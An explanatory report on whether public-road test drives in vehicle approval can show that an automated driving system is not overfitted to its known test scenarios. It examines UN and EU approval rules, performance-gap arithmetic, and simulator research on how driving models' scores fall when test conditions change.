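# Whether real-world test drives can show that an automated driving system is not overfitted to its test scenarios

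## The test drive and the claim it is meant to support

A real-world test drive is a supervised drive on public roads, in unstaged traffic, used to assess an automated driving system during the approval of a vehicle. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Those conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which the developer intends it to work. Some of these systems may still ask a person to take over. *The road to autonomous vehicles* (Hogan Lovells, 2021) sets out an international classification in which a Level 3 system does all the driving inside its ODD, but a user must stay ready to respond when the system requests it. Driver assistance, by contrast, steers, brakes or accelerates while a human remains responsible for the driving.

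Approval authorities, the public bodies that approve vehicle types, have long relied on staged tests with fixed speeds and distances. Suppose one such test is a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. The protocol sets the ADS car's speed at 50 km/h and the other car's at 10 km/h, and it fixes when the other car starts to move across. The developer knows these numbers, and its engineers repeat the manoeuvre until the car brakes in time on every attempt. The car passes the test. Later, on a public road, a van pulls in at 15 km/h, at a slightly different angle and with a parked lorry behind it, and the ADS brakes too late. The road and the weather are within the ODD, and a human driver would find the second cut-in no harder than the first.

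Engineers use "scenario" to mean a described traffic situation. An automated driving system is overfitted to its test scenarios if it handles the scenarios it was tuned on but does worse in other, comparable situations.

Small changes to a cut-in can matter a great deal. In *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022) staged a cut-in on a French proving ground, with a dummy car at 80 km/h and the test car at 120 km/h, to imitate a car joining a motorway. In the easier version, the dummy car would finish its lane change with its rear bumper just touching the test car's front bumper if neither vehicle changed speed. In the harder version, the test car had 1.5 seconds less to react, equivalent to 16.67 metres at a closing speed of 40 km/h. UTAC, which runs the proving ground, reported that the team's research car was the only vehicle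 to avoid every collision in the harder version without human help.

This does not prove that the other manufacturers' cars were overfitted. Less time to react makes the task harder for any driver, and Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues give no results for those cars in the easier version. UTAC described the cars as vehicles with automated driving functions, which could mean either ADSs in the strict sense or driver assistance.

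### Where the test drive came from

The European Commission warned in its *Background paper on the vehicle assessment and certification needs* (2016) that approval tests can assess only a limited number of situations, which may not be enough to demonstrate safety in all driving conditions. The same year, the European Transport Safety Council called for "driving tests" for automated vehicles (ITS International, *Automated vehicles need driving tests*, 2016).

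The version that reached the United Nations came from the carmakers. In March 2018, OICA, the world federation of national car industry associations, gave a first paper on certification, OICA (2018), to a UN group on automated driving. The group belonged to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. At the same session, the group agreed in principle to set up a task force on testing. The task force appeared to build on three "pillars" from OICA, according to *Task Force on Automated Vehicle Testing (TFAV)*, a page in GlobalAutoRegs' online index of the forum's papers. One of the task force's two subgroups dealt only with the "real world test drive". GlobalAutoRegs lists three sessions of that subgroup, in June, September and October 2018, with OICA papers at the first two.

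In September 2018 the forum's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, declined to endorse the subgroup's terms of reference, though it let the work continue. The session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving* (2018) records two objections relevant to the drive. Germany's expert asked whether anyone had yet agreed to the three pillars. China's expert pointed out that traffic conditions and rules differ between countries. This still matters because a drive in one country is evidence about the system in that country's traffic, and a developer can tune a system to local habits as easily as to a test protocol.

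A new working group then took over the subgroup's task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Validation Methods for Automated Driving (VMAD)*. OICA formally submitted its *Proposal for the Future Certification of Automated/Autonomous Driving Systems* (2018) in November. GRVA ran out of time to discuss it at the next session, and in March 2019 OICA took an updated "multi-pillar" version, *Future Certification of Automated Driving Systems* (2019), to the World Forum.

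Two months later, at a conference in Tianjin, Olivier Fontaine of OICA explained the purpose of each part (Fontaine, 2019, *Harmonization*). The audit examines how the developer designed and tested the system. It includes simulation, which can vary distances and speeds far more widely than a track allows. Track tests, staged on a closed road, cover critical scenarios, which are technically difficult for the system and could cause severe injuries. They are also used to check the simulation tools. The test drive covers the system's overall behaviour in what Fontaine called "non-simulated traffic on public roads".

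He illustrated the division with the example of a pedestrian. A pedestrian using a crosswalk is typical traffic and belongs in the test drive. If an obstacle hides the pedestrian, the scenario is critical and belongs on the track. If a cyclist is also overtaking at that moment, the scenario is a rare and complex edge case and belongs in the audit and its simulations.

Fontaine gave the test drive several purposes, two of which matter most here: to "show that the system has not been optimized on specific test scenarios" and, separately, to assess whether the system "achieves a performance comparable to an experienced driver". He also included a check of the ODD and of the user's controls and displays.

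One of his slides also placed the proposal in a sequence that began with physical tests, then added audits of complex electronics, and then Real Drive Emissions, the measurement of exhaust gases on the road. The comparison with emissions testing is fair, because a laboratory emissions cycle is a known series of speeds, and an engine can be tuned to it much as an ADS can be tuned to a known cut-in.

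Other bodies also adopted the drive, but for a somewhat different purpose. Minarini (2019), in *Type Approval and Compliance testing for safety*, presented the view of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. He called the drive a "final verification" that the vehicle can handle real traffic, and listed adapting to the surroundings, keeping within safety limits, dealing with other road users and handing control back to the driver. He listed neither overfitting nor the experienced driver. He addressed fixed protocols only for track testing, where he wanted tests to be selected at random.

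French officials took a similar approach in *Automated driving safety validation* (2020), a working paper by the Direction générale des infrastructures, des transports et de la mer and the Direction générale de l'énergie et du climat. They wanted open-road tests mainly to check compliance with the ODD, ordinary scenarios and interaction with other road users. They doubted that a drive with no control over events would be accepted, especially because of the situations it might miss, and they recommended randomising tests, especially standardised track tests, to widen coverage. The paper was a draft, not a formal French position, but it suggests that specialists who favoured road drives did not expect road drives alone to deal with overfitting.

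UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for a global technical regulation, keeps the same basic combination, requiring manufacturers to validate a system by virtual, track and real-world testing.

### Overfitting as a performance gap

Fontaine's wording makes the drive hard to judge, because an examiner on the road sees only how the car behaves, not whether the developer optimised the system on particular scenarios. Such optimisation is not a fault in itself. Engineers routinely find a situation that the system handles badly, describe it as a scenario and work on it until the system can handle it. This is good engineering unless the improvement fails to carry over to similar situations, which a test can in principle measure.

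The measure is the performance gap, the difference between performance on known test scenarios and on comparable new situations in the same ODD. With failure rates it is a subtraction:

performance gap = failure rate in new situations − failure rate in known scenarios

Someone has to decide before the test drive what counts as a failure. For a cut-in, it could be a collision or any moment when the safety driver has to take over to prevent one.

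Suppose an ADS runs the known cut-ins 1,000 times and fails in 10, a rate of 1%. It is then tested on 200 cut-ins of the same difficulty and within the same ODD that the developer did not use for tuning, and fails in 12, a rate of 6%. The performance gap is 5 percentage points. An authority that looked only at the known scenarios would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of six.

This definition depends heavily on the new cut-ins being comparable to the known ones. If the new cut-ins leave less time to react, as in the harder version at the French proving ground, a higher failure rate may show only that the test was harder. One way to check is to run both sets with a driver or another system that was not specially prepared for the known cut-ins. If that failure rate also rises by 5 points, the new set is more difficult.

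A test drive on a public road is more likely to hide overfitting than to suggest it falsely. OICA's scheme tests critical scenarios on the track and typical traffic in the test drive, so a direct comparison sets hard situations against easy ones. Galassi and Lagrange (2020) report in *New approaches for automated vehicles certification* that the German research project PEGASUS assumed at the outset that critical scenarios are rare and randomly distributed in real traffic, and that most motorway driving contains none.

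Suppose the same imaginary system again meets 200 cut-ins on its drive, but only 10 are as tight as those in the protocol. It fails in 6% of the tight cut-ins and 0.1% of the 190 gentle ones, so the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.06 + 190 × 0.001, or about 0.8. That is a failure rate of 0.4%, which is lower than the 1% on the track. Subtracting one rate from the other would suggest that the system does better on the road than in its tests, even though its performance gap in tight cut-ins is still 5 percentage points.

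A good result on the road is therefore weak evidence against overfitting until someone has sorted the situations by difficulty and compared those of similar difficulty. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues regard open-road tests as less prone to overfitting than track tests, but still vulnerable to it if the developer knows the test area in advance.

### Two faults that look similar

A system can drive badly on the road without being overfitted. If it fails in 6% of the known cut-ins and 6% of the new ones, the performance gap is zero. The system is poor at cut-ins in general, which the track tests should already have revealed, so no special drive is needed to find the problem. More varied training scenarios may not fix it, since the cause could be a weak sensor or slow brakes.

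The other fault concerns the ODD. Suppose a system whose ODD is a dry motorway in daylight mishandles a cut-in on a wet road at night. That failure does not belong in the performance gap, because the developer never claimed that the system could drive there. But it may show that the system failed to detect that it had left its ODD, or detected this and kept driving, which is just as serious. An examiner should record it as a separate finding, which requires a precise description of the ODD before the drive and a record of the weather, light, road surface and traffic during it. Without both, a developer can blame almost any failure on unsuitable conditions, and a critic can attribute it to overfitting.

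### Two claims that need different evidence

A system can be free of overfitting without being as good as an experienced driver, and vice versa. The two claims are easy to confuse because a smooth drive through ordinary traffic seems to support both.

Suppose experienced drivers fail in 2% of the new cut-ins. A system that fails in 6% of the known cut-ins and 6% of the new ones is not overfitted, but it is three times as likely to fail as the drivers. A system that fails in 0.1% of the known cut-ins and 1% of the new ones is clearly overfitted, because its failure rate rises tenfold outside the scenarios it was tuned on. Even so, it fails half as often as the drivers in the new cut-ins.

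The second system might well be the better one to have on the road, but its performance gap reduces confidence in the rest of its approval file. If the known cut-ins made the system look ten times safer than it was, the known tests for pedestrians, roadworks and junctions may have done the same, and its margin over a human driver could be smaller or absent in those situations. The authority can trust the first system's test results, although they are bad.

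The absence of overfitting matters mainly for how far an authority may rely on its other tests, while the comparison with a driver concerns how safely the system drives. To support the claim that the system is not overfitted, an examiner needs its results on the known scenarios and some assurance that the new situations were new to the developer. This does not require a human driver. To compare the system with a driver, the examiner needs a human reference from the same kind of roads and traffic, which may be a driver, a driver model or a crash rate. The scenarios the developer used for tuning do not matter for that comparison. Fontaine's slides do not specify who counts as an experienced driver, or how close a performance must come to be "comparable".

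## What approval rules require of a public-road drive

UN Regulation 157, UN Regulation 171 and the EU rule for fully automated vehicles all require a check on public roads. Fontaine's first purpose for such a drive was to show that the developer had not optimised the system on specific test scenarios, but the road-test provisions in these rules don't mention overfitting. An authority can still use the drive to look for it, because each rule allows the authority some choice of situations, though how much varies by rule.

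The rules cover different kinds of system. UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping systems, a type of ADS that drives on motorways and may also change lanes. UN Regulation 171 applies to driver assistance, so a good drive under it is evidence about a system that a human was supervising. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. UN Regulation 185, which the World Forum adopted in June 2026, applies to ADSs in general and relies much less on prescribed tests. The three older rules compare as follows.

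| | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 171 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | ADS for motorway lanes | Driver assistance | ADS in fully automated vehicles |
| Is a drive compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a check "in real driving conditions" |
| Who chooses the route? | The authority | The authority | The manufacturer and the authority settle the test site |
| Minimum duration | 5 hours in heavy congestion and 10 in free flow, or 16 hours of testing | No fixed time | No fixed time |
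| What does the examiner record? | 13 kinds of data | The drive itself, plus any data the authority requests | Test conditions, measurements and results |
| Is there a pass mark? | Technical requirements, but no overall score | Technical requirements, but no overall score | Technical requirements, but no overall score |
| Stated purpose | To assess normal operation and complement the audit and track tests | To assess behaviour in normal real-world conditions | To check overall behaviour, including compliance with traffic rules |

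### Who chooses the roads

Under Regulation 157, the authority chooses the routes, the time of day and the environmental conditions. UNECE requires the drive to cover different light levels and include demanding situations such as tight bends and merging traffic. The system must come close to the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), for example when visibility changes or the ODD ends suddenly. Regulation 171 gives the authority almost the same powers over test drives of driver assistance systems.

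These powers help an examiner who wants an unseen route, meaning one the developer did not know of or use for tuning. But neither rule's road-test provisions require the authority to keep the route secret. A developer could learn the route in advance, or guess it from the situations the drive must include, and the drive would still comply.

Regulation 157 is stricter about the traffic on a test drive than about the route. The other road users must be "naïve", so a drive on a public road closed to other traffic counts as a track test. Engineers may add monitoring equipment, but they must not modify the systems that drive the car. They must also keep visible changes, such as extra cameras, to a minimum, so that other drivers do not behave differently around the car. These conditions prevent a developer from installing special software for the drive, but the developer could still tune the production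 software to known scenarios.

The EU text gives the manufacturer a larger role by letting it agree with the authority on the site for physical tests, either on roads within the ODD or at a facility that reproduces those conditions. The text labels three groups of tests "on-road": junctions and roundabouts, traffic rules and road infrastructure, and parking. Some of these call for a car or motorcycle "target" as the lead vehicle, which suggests that the examiner may arrange the encounter. An arranged encounter on a public road is closer to a track test because someone has chosen the speeds and positions in advance.

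Some of these vehicles may have no unseen route to be tested on. A shuttle whose ODD is one fixed route will probably have driven it many times before approval, and tuning it to that route is part of making it safe. Other road users and the weather can still be new to it, as can temporary roadworks, which the EU tests include where relevant to the ODD.

The country where the drive takes place also matters. According to the UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests*, the demonstration drive for a lane keeping system takes place in the country where the manufacturer and the technical service, which tests for the authority, carry out the real-world test. A country that accepts the approval without its own drive relies on evidence from foreign traffic, the problem China's expert raised in 2018.

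### How long the drive lasts and what has to happen

Of the three older rules, only Regulation 157 sets a minimum number of hours on the road. The system must operate for at least 5 hours in heavily congested traffic, where it brakes and accelerates often and averages between 15 and 55 km/h. If its ODD includes free-flowing traffic, it must also operate for at least 10 hours in such traffic.

UNECE also allows the authority to stop after 16 hours of testing once all the mandatory situations have occurred, even if the drive has not reached the separate totals. A drive with 13 hours in free flow and 3 in heavy congestion could therefore be long enough.

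Most of the mandatory situations occur in ordinary driving. The car must obey speed limits, respond to road signs on at least three occasions, follow a heavy vehicle and handle another vehicle merging from an entry lane. It must approach stop-and-go traffic at least ten times, at different initial speeds. If it can change lanes by itself, it must merge at the end of a lane at least five times in heavy congestion. The examiner also checks that the driver can override the system and that the system does not start in a town.

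UNECE recommends but does not require that the test drive include a tight cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into too small a gap ahead of the car. The same applies to work zones, tunnels, approaching emergency vehicles and motorcycles as lead vehicles. The authority must aim to cover these situations, but if they do not occur, the manufacturer may provide results from its own validation tests instead.

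There is a practical reason for this, since an authority cannot ask strangers to cut in dangerously. But it is a serious weakness if the drive is meant to detect overfitting. Suppose the system from the earlier example, which fails in 1% of known cut-ins and 6% of new ones, completes its drive without meeting a tight cut-in. The only evidence on tight cut-ins in the approval file then comes from the track tests and the manufacturer's own tests. If the manufacturer tuned the system on the scenarios in both, both will show a failure rate of about 1%, and the file will contain no evidence of the 6% rate on new cut-ins.

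For driver assistance, UNECE sets no fixed duration, but the drive must last long enough for the authority to assess the relevant requirements. The route must include the manoeuvres the manufacturer has declared, such as selecting a lane, taking a turn or leaving a roundabout, but the drive excludes "safety critical and failure related scenarios". If a relevant situation does not occur, the manufacturer again supplies evidence from its own validation.

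The EU text does not specify a duration or distance for its on-road tests. It requires a lane-keeping test to last at least 5 minutes, but that test takes place on a track. The European Commission also requires that on-road tests take place "without any risk to other road users". No drive in ordinary traffic is free of risk, and an authority that tries to come close to that condition will avoid the situations in which overfitting would be most dangerous.

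### What the examiner records and what counts as a pass

The 13 kinds of data under Regulation 157 include the car's speed, acceleration and position in its lane, the distance and relative speed of the vehicles ahead and behind, and the movement of vehicles in the adjacent lane. Nobody may alter or remove any of the data. The examiner must also assess any period in which the system left its ODD by mistake and kept driving, the separate finding described earlier.

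UNECE allows the examiner to use the car's internal data instead of external measuring equipment, provided that someone has assessed the data's margin of error. This is a sensible compromise for most measurements, but it could hide a failure of perception. If the car does not detect a motorcycle, it will not record the distance to it, so the examiner needs a separate video or sensor record to notice the omission.

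The same data could help to compare road situations with track tests of similar difficulty. In one of its two methods for grading cut-ins, Regulation 157 calls a collision avoidable if braking below 5 m/s² is enough to prevent it, and difficult if the car has to brake harder. If even 7.6 m/s² is not enough, the collision is unavoidable. An examiner can make a rough estimate from the recorded gap and closing speed:

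required braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

Suppose a car cuts in and the ADS is closing on it at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s). With a gap of 20 metres, the ADS must brake at about 3.1 m/s², and the cut-in is avoidable. With a gap of 10 metres, it must brake at about 6.2 m/s², and the cut-in is difficult. The braking actually needed is higher because the formula leaves out the system's reaction time. The road-test annex does not require the examiner to sort encounters this way or compare them with track results, so an authority that wants to estimate a performance gap has to plan this itself.

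None of the three rules sets an overall score for the drive or a permitted number of errors. Under Regulation 157, the pass criteria come only from the technical requirements. The examiner measures time gaps and lane position against those requirements. The examiner must judge other points at least qualitatively, such as whether the car obeys traffic rules, brakes for no reason or cooperates when traffic merges. The European Commission adds that the vehicle should not disrupt traffic, for instance by repeatedly stopping in its lane.

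The requirements in both texts apply across the whole range of conditions in which the system is designed to work, including values that no test has used. In the opening example, the manufacturer could not defend the late braking on the grounds that the van was 5 km/h too fast for the protocol. A system that works only at the test values therefore does not comply with the law, but the authority can act on this only if it encounters or creates a situation in which the system fails.

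Regulation 171 is more flexible, because a human driver is supposed to make up for the system's limits. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions* (2024) explains the three kinds of wording used in the regulation's requirements. The system must always meet a requirement with a plain "shall". It should generally meet a "shall aim to" requirement, but circumstances may prevent it. For "shall be designed to", the authority judges the design, because performance is hard to verify directly. One late reaction on the road could therefore be a clear failure under "shall", but only a reason for further questions under "shall aim to".

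The EU's model report has an entry for the examiner's reasons for choosing the test scenarios. An examiner concerned about overfitting could use it to state which situations were new to the manufacturer and the evidence for that, though the form does not require either.

The EU's revision of March 2026 left these road-test provisions unchanged. In the annex that contains them, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed only a diagram and a rule on suppliers and other partners. Most of the new material concerns automated valet parking, which the Commission wants to allow in unlimited numbers; the previous scheme allowed only 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. For valet parking, the manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a list, while the authority now sets the criteria for passing and can demand extra scenarios.

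### The closest rule to a test for overfitting

The most useful provision against overfitting is in the track tests for driver assistance. For most situations, Regulation 171 specifies a base test with fixed values, followed by extended tests that vary them. In one base cut-in test, the test car travels at 50 km/h and the other vehicle at 10 km/h, as in the opening example. Another uses 120 and 70 km/h, with 1.5 seconds left before a collision when the lane change ends.

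The extended tests then change the type of vehicle, the speeds, the time to collision and the sideways acceleration. UNECE states that they must show the system is "not unreasonably changing the control strategy". If a car brakes early and smoothly for the standard dummy but late for a van making a similar manoeuvre, the authority would have grounds to ask why.

This is close to measuring the gap in performance between a known scenario (the base test) and new ones (the extended tests). The same method applies to other road users. In the base test, for example, a pedestrian stands in the car's path facing away, and the extended tests turn the pedestrian round, change their size or move them to one side.

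The clause is still not a full test for overfitting. It sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonably", and some of the variations are harder than the base test, so a worse result may be reasonable. A manufacturer can also prepare for the listed types of variation, although it does not know the exact values. Because the clause covers driver assistance, results under it do not show how an ADS would behave.

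Authorities have similar freedom under the other two rules. The European Commission requires them to define different combinations of speed, target position, road curve and other test values. Under Regulation 157, they may add tests within the ODD, and UNECE expects the audit, the track tests and the drive together to show where a system needs further assessment. This suggests that the drive can help examiners choose further track tests. If the car handles a gentle cut-in awkwardly on the road, the examiner can reproduce it on a track and vary the speed and gap to see whether the problem gets worse as the situation differs more from the known scenarios.

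### Confirmatory testing in the 2026 UN rules

UN Regulation 185 extends UN approval to a much wider range of vehicles. The World Forum adopted it at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026 for cars, buses, goods vehicles and two categories of light vehicle (UNECE, 2026). Governments were due to vote on a matching global technical regulation at the same session. In preparation, the World Forum had endorsed guidelines on safety requirements and test methods for ADSs in November 2024. According to UNECE, an annex to these guidelines covered track and real-world testing.

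According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted both regulations said in March 2026 that they rely less than earlier rules on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. He said they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use. A safety management system is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find and control risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough.

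The manufacturer therefore produces much of the evidence, including the real-world tests that the global regulation requires it to run. The authority checks the manufacturer's claims itself through confirmatory testing, which UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) places under compliance assessment. A later draft, dated 15 May 2026, describes possible approaches to confirmatory testing but cannot create new obligations.

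UNECE's summaries of the regulations and the guidance do not mention a minimum duration for confirmatory tests, a rule on who chooses the roads, or overfitting. Summaries can omit such details, so the full texts may still cover them.

This approach could suit a test for overfitting better than a fixed list of road situations. An authority could ask the manufacturer to claim in its safety case that the system's failure rate in new cut-ins is, for example, at most 1 percentage point above its rate in known ones. The authority could then check that figure with cut-ins of its own choosing. If the safety case contains no such claim, a confirmatory test can still find poor driving, but there is no stated performance gap to check.

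The authority that grants an approval has a special responsibility, because a weak confirmatory test in one country may affect drivers in several others that receive the approved vehicles. When the Swiss representative asked whether a paragraph on the powers of authorities would also apply in the receiving countries, the British representative answered that it would apply only to the granting authority.

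China is preparing its own national regulation. According to UNECE, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that this regulation builds on the draft global one and adds more detailed provisions. Tests under the UN rules may therefore not satisfy the Chinese authorities.

### Testing that continues after approval

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426 never resolves the uncertainties of automated driving. He says nobody can fully inspect or verify such a system in a laboratory, partly because some of its behaviour emerges only when it interacts with an open environment. Regulators respond by restricting the system to an ODD, testing its overall behaviour instead of its individual components, and relying on road tests and surveillance after sale.

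According to Eriksson, the last of these changes removes the boundary between testing and use. After the authority approves the vehicle, both the technology and the rules continue to change as experience accumulates. The public become subjects in an experiment that continues after the vehicles reach the market.

Regulators accept part of this description but conclude instead that tests should be combined with other evidence. The European Commission says these systems are so complex that tests must be supplemented with the manufacturer's evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. For driver assistance, UNECE argues that combining audits, track tests, road tests and monitoring compensates for uncertainty about situations not tested directly. A longer list of fixed tests would still leave situations out and would give developers more known scenarios to tune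 for.

The regulators' argument is sound only if the different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Suppose track tests miss 20% of overfitted systems, and a review of the manufacturer's documents also misses 20%. If the errors are independent, 4% of overfitted systems (0.2 × 0.2) pass both checks. If the documents rely on the same scenarios as the track tests, both checks may miss the same systems, and the share that passes both could stay close to 20%.

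A public-road drive can reduce that overlap if the authority chooses situations that the manufacturer did not use for development. The EU text makes this harder than necessary, because the manufacturer helps choose the test site and supplies the evidence for conditions that the authority has not tested. Eriksson's criticism is justified in this respect. Any approval procedure would leave some uncertainty, but the authority could remove more of it before approval by insisting on new situations.

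## Identifying what the system could have been tuned to

An authority can choose situations that are new to the developer only if it knows which ones the developer has already encountered. It needs to know this even when the developer acts in good faith, because a system can become overfitted without anyone trying to cheat.

### How a test loses its independence

Suppose a team has a library of 50 simulated cut-ins, and its system fails three of them. The engineers study the failures, decide that the system reacts too late to slow cars, change the software, and run the library again. If the failures disappear and no new ones appear, they keep the change. Otherwise they undo it and try something else. The twentieth version passes all 50 cut-ins, and the team submits it for approval.

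The team used the 50 cut-ins to choose the version, so a perfect result on them is no longer independent evidence of how that version drives. The last change may have corrected a general weakness, so that the system also does better in other cut-ins, or it may have corrected the braking only for the speeds and gaps in the library.

Luck can also produce a perfect result. Suppose that none of the 20 versions is better than the first, and that each fails in 6% of all possible cut-ins:

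chance that a given version passes all 50 = 0.94^50 ≈ 4.5%

chance that at least one of 20 versions does = 1 − (1 − 0.045)^20 ≈ 60%

The second line assumes that the versions fail independently. Versions of the same software tend to fail in the same situations, so the real chance would be lower, though it still rises with each version the team tries. In 50 new cut-ins, the chosen version would still fail about three times.

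Fresh cut-ins solve the problem only once. If the engineers change the system in response to the results, those cut-ins become part of development too.

Machine learning can tune a system to its tests more directly. If the examples used to train a driving model include the test scenarios or close copies of them, the model can memorise the right responses. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes a model prepared for a competition in CARLA, a driving simulator with numbered imaginary towns. The organisers supplied training routes in Town 12 and validation routes in Town 13. For the final entry, which the organisers judged on secret routes in Town 14, the team added 194,000 frames of data from Town 13 to its other 337,000. The team reported this openly and had good reason to want more data, but Town 13 could no longer serve as an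 independent check on that entry.

### What a system can learn too well

Only a few numbers define a staged manoeuvre. In the cut-in test of Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for consumers, the protocol fixes how far the other car moves sideways (3.5 metres) and the time to collision when it finishes moving. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's ADS with this and similar protocols for driver assistance and emergency braking. The ADS often avoided the conflict before it began, so the team made some tests harder and, in the cut-in, reduced the distance from 7.5 metres to 3. The ADS avoided a collision in every run. Avoiding collisions after such changes is some evidence that the ADS was not tuned to the protocols' numbers, though all the authors worked for Waymo.

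In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found the opposite in a research model that receives the exact positions of objects from the CARLA simulator instead of camera images. They placed the simulated car at different distances from roadworks that blocked its lane. At moderate distances, the model planned a safe lane change. Close to the roadworks, it planned much the same gentle curve, which would have ended in a collision. The model had learned from a rule-based driver that always changed lanes in nearly the same way.

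A system can also learn how the test equipment looks and moves. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues describe track dummies that move stiffly in straight lines, one at a time, against an empty background. Real pedestrians are rarely so easy to see. In the CARLA simulator, the PlanT 2.0 model had learned to react to traffic cones. When the cones were removed from the roadworks, it did not react to the large warning sign still in the lane. When the whole site was moved into the opposite lane, it still swerved.

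Testers may also change the surroundings to prepare for a test. Waymo's ADS slowed down for a junction near the test lane. To keep the car at the required speed, Schnelle and colleagues removed one arm of the junction and its stop sign from the car's digital map, and covered the signs on the track. They documented these changes, but an assessor needs to know about them because a car on a public road will not have a map edited for a test.

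A system could have been tuned to the way simulated traffic behaves. Many simulators control the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. One successful planner, PDM-Closed, extends the same formula, according to *CaRL* (2025). Such a planner may do well partly because the traffic around it follows similar rules. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tested this by controlling the other cars with a model learned from data, which should make them interact more realistically, and the rule-based planners' scores fell.

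The effect varies widely between planners. *CaRL* reports that Diffusion Planner scored 90 out of 100 when the other cars repeated recorded movements, but 83 when they reacted according to the formula. The planner that *CaRL* introduces scored 91.3 and 90.6. An authority therefore cannot correct for simulated traffic by deducting a standard number of points.

The scoring rule can also distort development. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Zimmerlin and colleagues pointed out that this rule encourages entrants to end a route early. Suppose each infraction multiplies the score by 0.7, and a car commits one in every tenth of the route. It scores 100 × 0.7^10, or about 2.8, if it finishes, but 30 × 0.7^3, or about 10.3, if it stops after three tenths. In another simulator, nuPlan, some scoring rules penalise even a good plan if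 it departs from what the recorded human driver did, according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026).

A high score may not even require the system to look at the traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested this in *Driving on Memory* using NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a model is given one moment of a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. They took a camera-based model called DrivoR and replaced its view of the scene with information stored from earlier drives at the same place. The model still received the car's speed and acceleration and a navigation command. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras, although it could not detect a pedestrian in front of the car.

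Löwens and colleagues explain this partly by the short time span and by cautious driving. The car's initial acceleration also shows whether the human driver had already begun to brake. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 CARLA routes that last longer and each start from a standstill. On these routes, the version without cameras scored only 34.7, against 61.0 for the version with cameras. An assessor who receives simulation results should therefore ask what a system could score without reacting to anyone.

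### An early comparison of test methods

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues encountered the problem in track tests of predictive functions, which try to anticipate what other road users will do. Their research car, from the University of Alcalá in Spain, carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In the cut-in tests described earlier, the predictive system recognised the lane change after 0.77 seconds on average, compared with 1.56 seconds for a simpler method and about 1.08 seconds for people.

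The tests with pedestrians had more mixed results. In one, a dummy walked beside the road, stopped, turned its head towards the car and then crossed. The car used the visible face as a sign that the pedestrian was about to cross, and stopped 6 to 7 metres away. In another, a dummy stepped out from behind a parked car while the test car was travelling at 40 km/h. The car stopped 3 centimetres short, and prediction did not help because there was nothing to see in advance. Prediction also did not help with the cyclist dummy, which rode straight ahead.

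UTAC, the proving ground's operator, gave the car full points on the tests that matched Euro NCAP's. The team did not set out to measure overfitting, but the head-turning dummy shows how overfitting could arise. A system that had learned to brake only after seeing a turned head would pass that test but fail to brake for someone looking at a phone. The Spanish car also stopped for dummies that did not turn their heads, so there is no sign that it had this fault.

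The team then compared the test methods. Simulation is cheap, repeatable and easy to vary, but it is the least realistic method and lacks the behaviour of real people. Putting a real car on a test bench with simulated traffic is more realistic. Track tests are more realistic still, but they allow little variation, and the dummies do not respond to the car. Only open-road tests include real road users, but the tester controls very little in them.

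The team thinks a developer who knows the test conditions beforehand can overfit a system to any of these methods. Track tests are more vulnerable than open-road tests because they repeat a few situations exactly. However, the team divided the situations much as OICA did and left only typical ones to the open road, so open-road tests, which are the hardest to prepare for, miss most of the dangerous ones.

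This comparison is expert judgement, as the team did not measure how one system performed under both known and unknown conditions. The team advised adding random deviations to the dummies' paths, using several dummies at once, varying their clothing and including aborted manoeuvres, such as a pedestrian who walks to the kerb and stays there. Aborted manoeuvres are useful because a system that has learned to brake whenever the dummy moves will brake for them unnecessarily.

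### How far scores fall when the test changes

Researchers have since measured the difference, though with research models in simulators and on recorded drives, not with approved ADSs. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes closest to measuring the performance gap. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same location and traffic but one deliberate change. The 17 types of change include badly parked cars, unfamiliar obstacles, animals in place of pedestrians and a completely blocked road.

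All seven models tested did worse on the changed routes. On average, the success rate fell by 22.8% of its starting value, or about 15 percentage points, the unit used for the performance gap. The success rate of SimLingo, a model that combines vision and language, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a gap of 24.3 points. Someone who saw only its results on the standard routes would have expected it to fail about one route in five, but it failed nearly half of the changed routes.

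Not all of this is overfitting. In one group of routes, a wall blocks the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it, which makes the task harder as well as new. As a check, Gerstenecker and colleagues ran a rule-based driver with perfect knowledge of the simulation, and its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. This shows that the changed routes are solvable, but not that they are as difficult as the originals, because the researchers had extended that driver to handle them.

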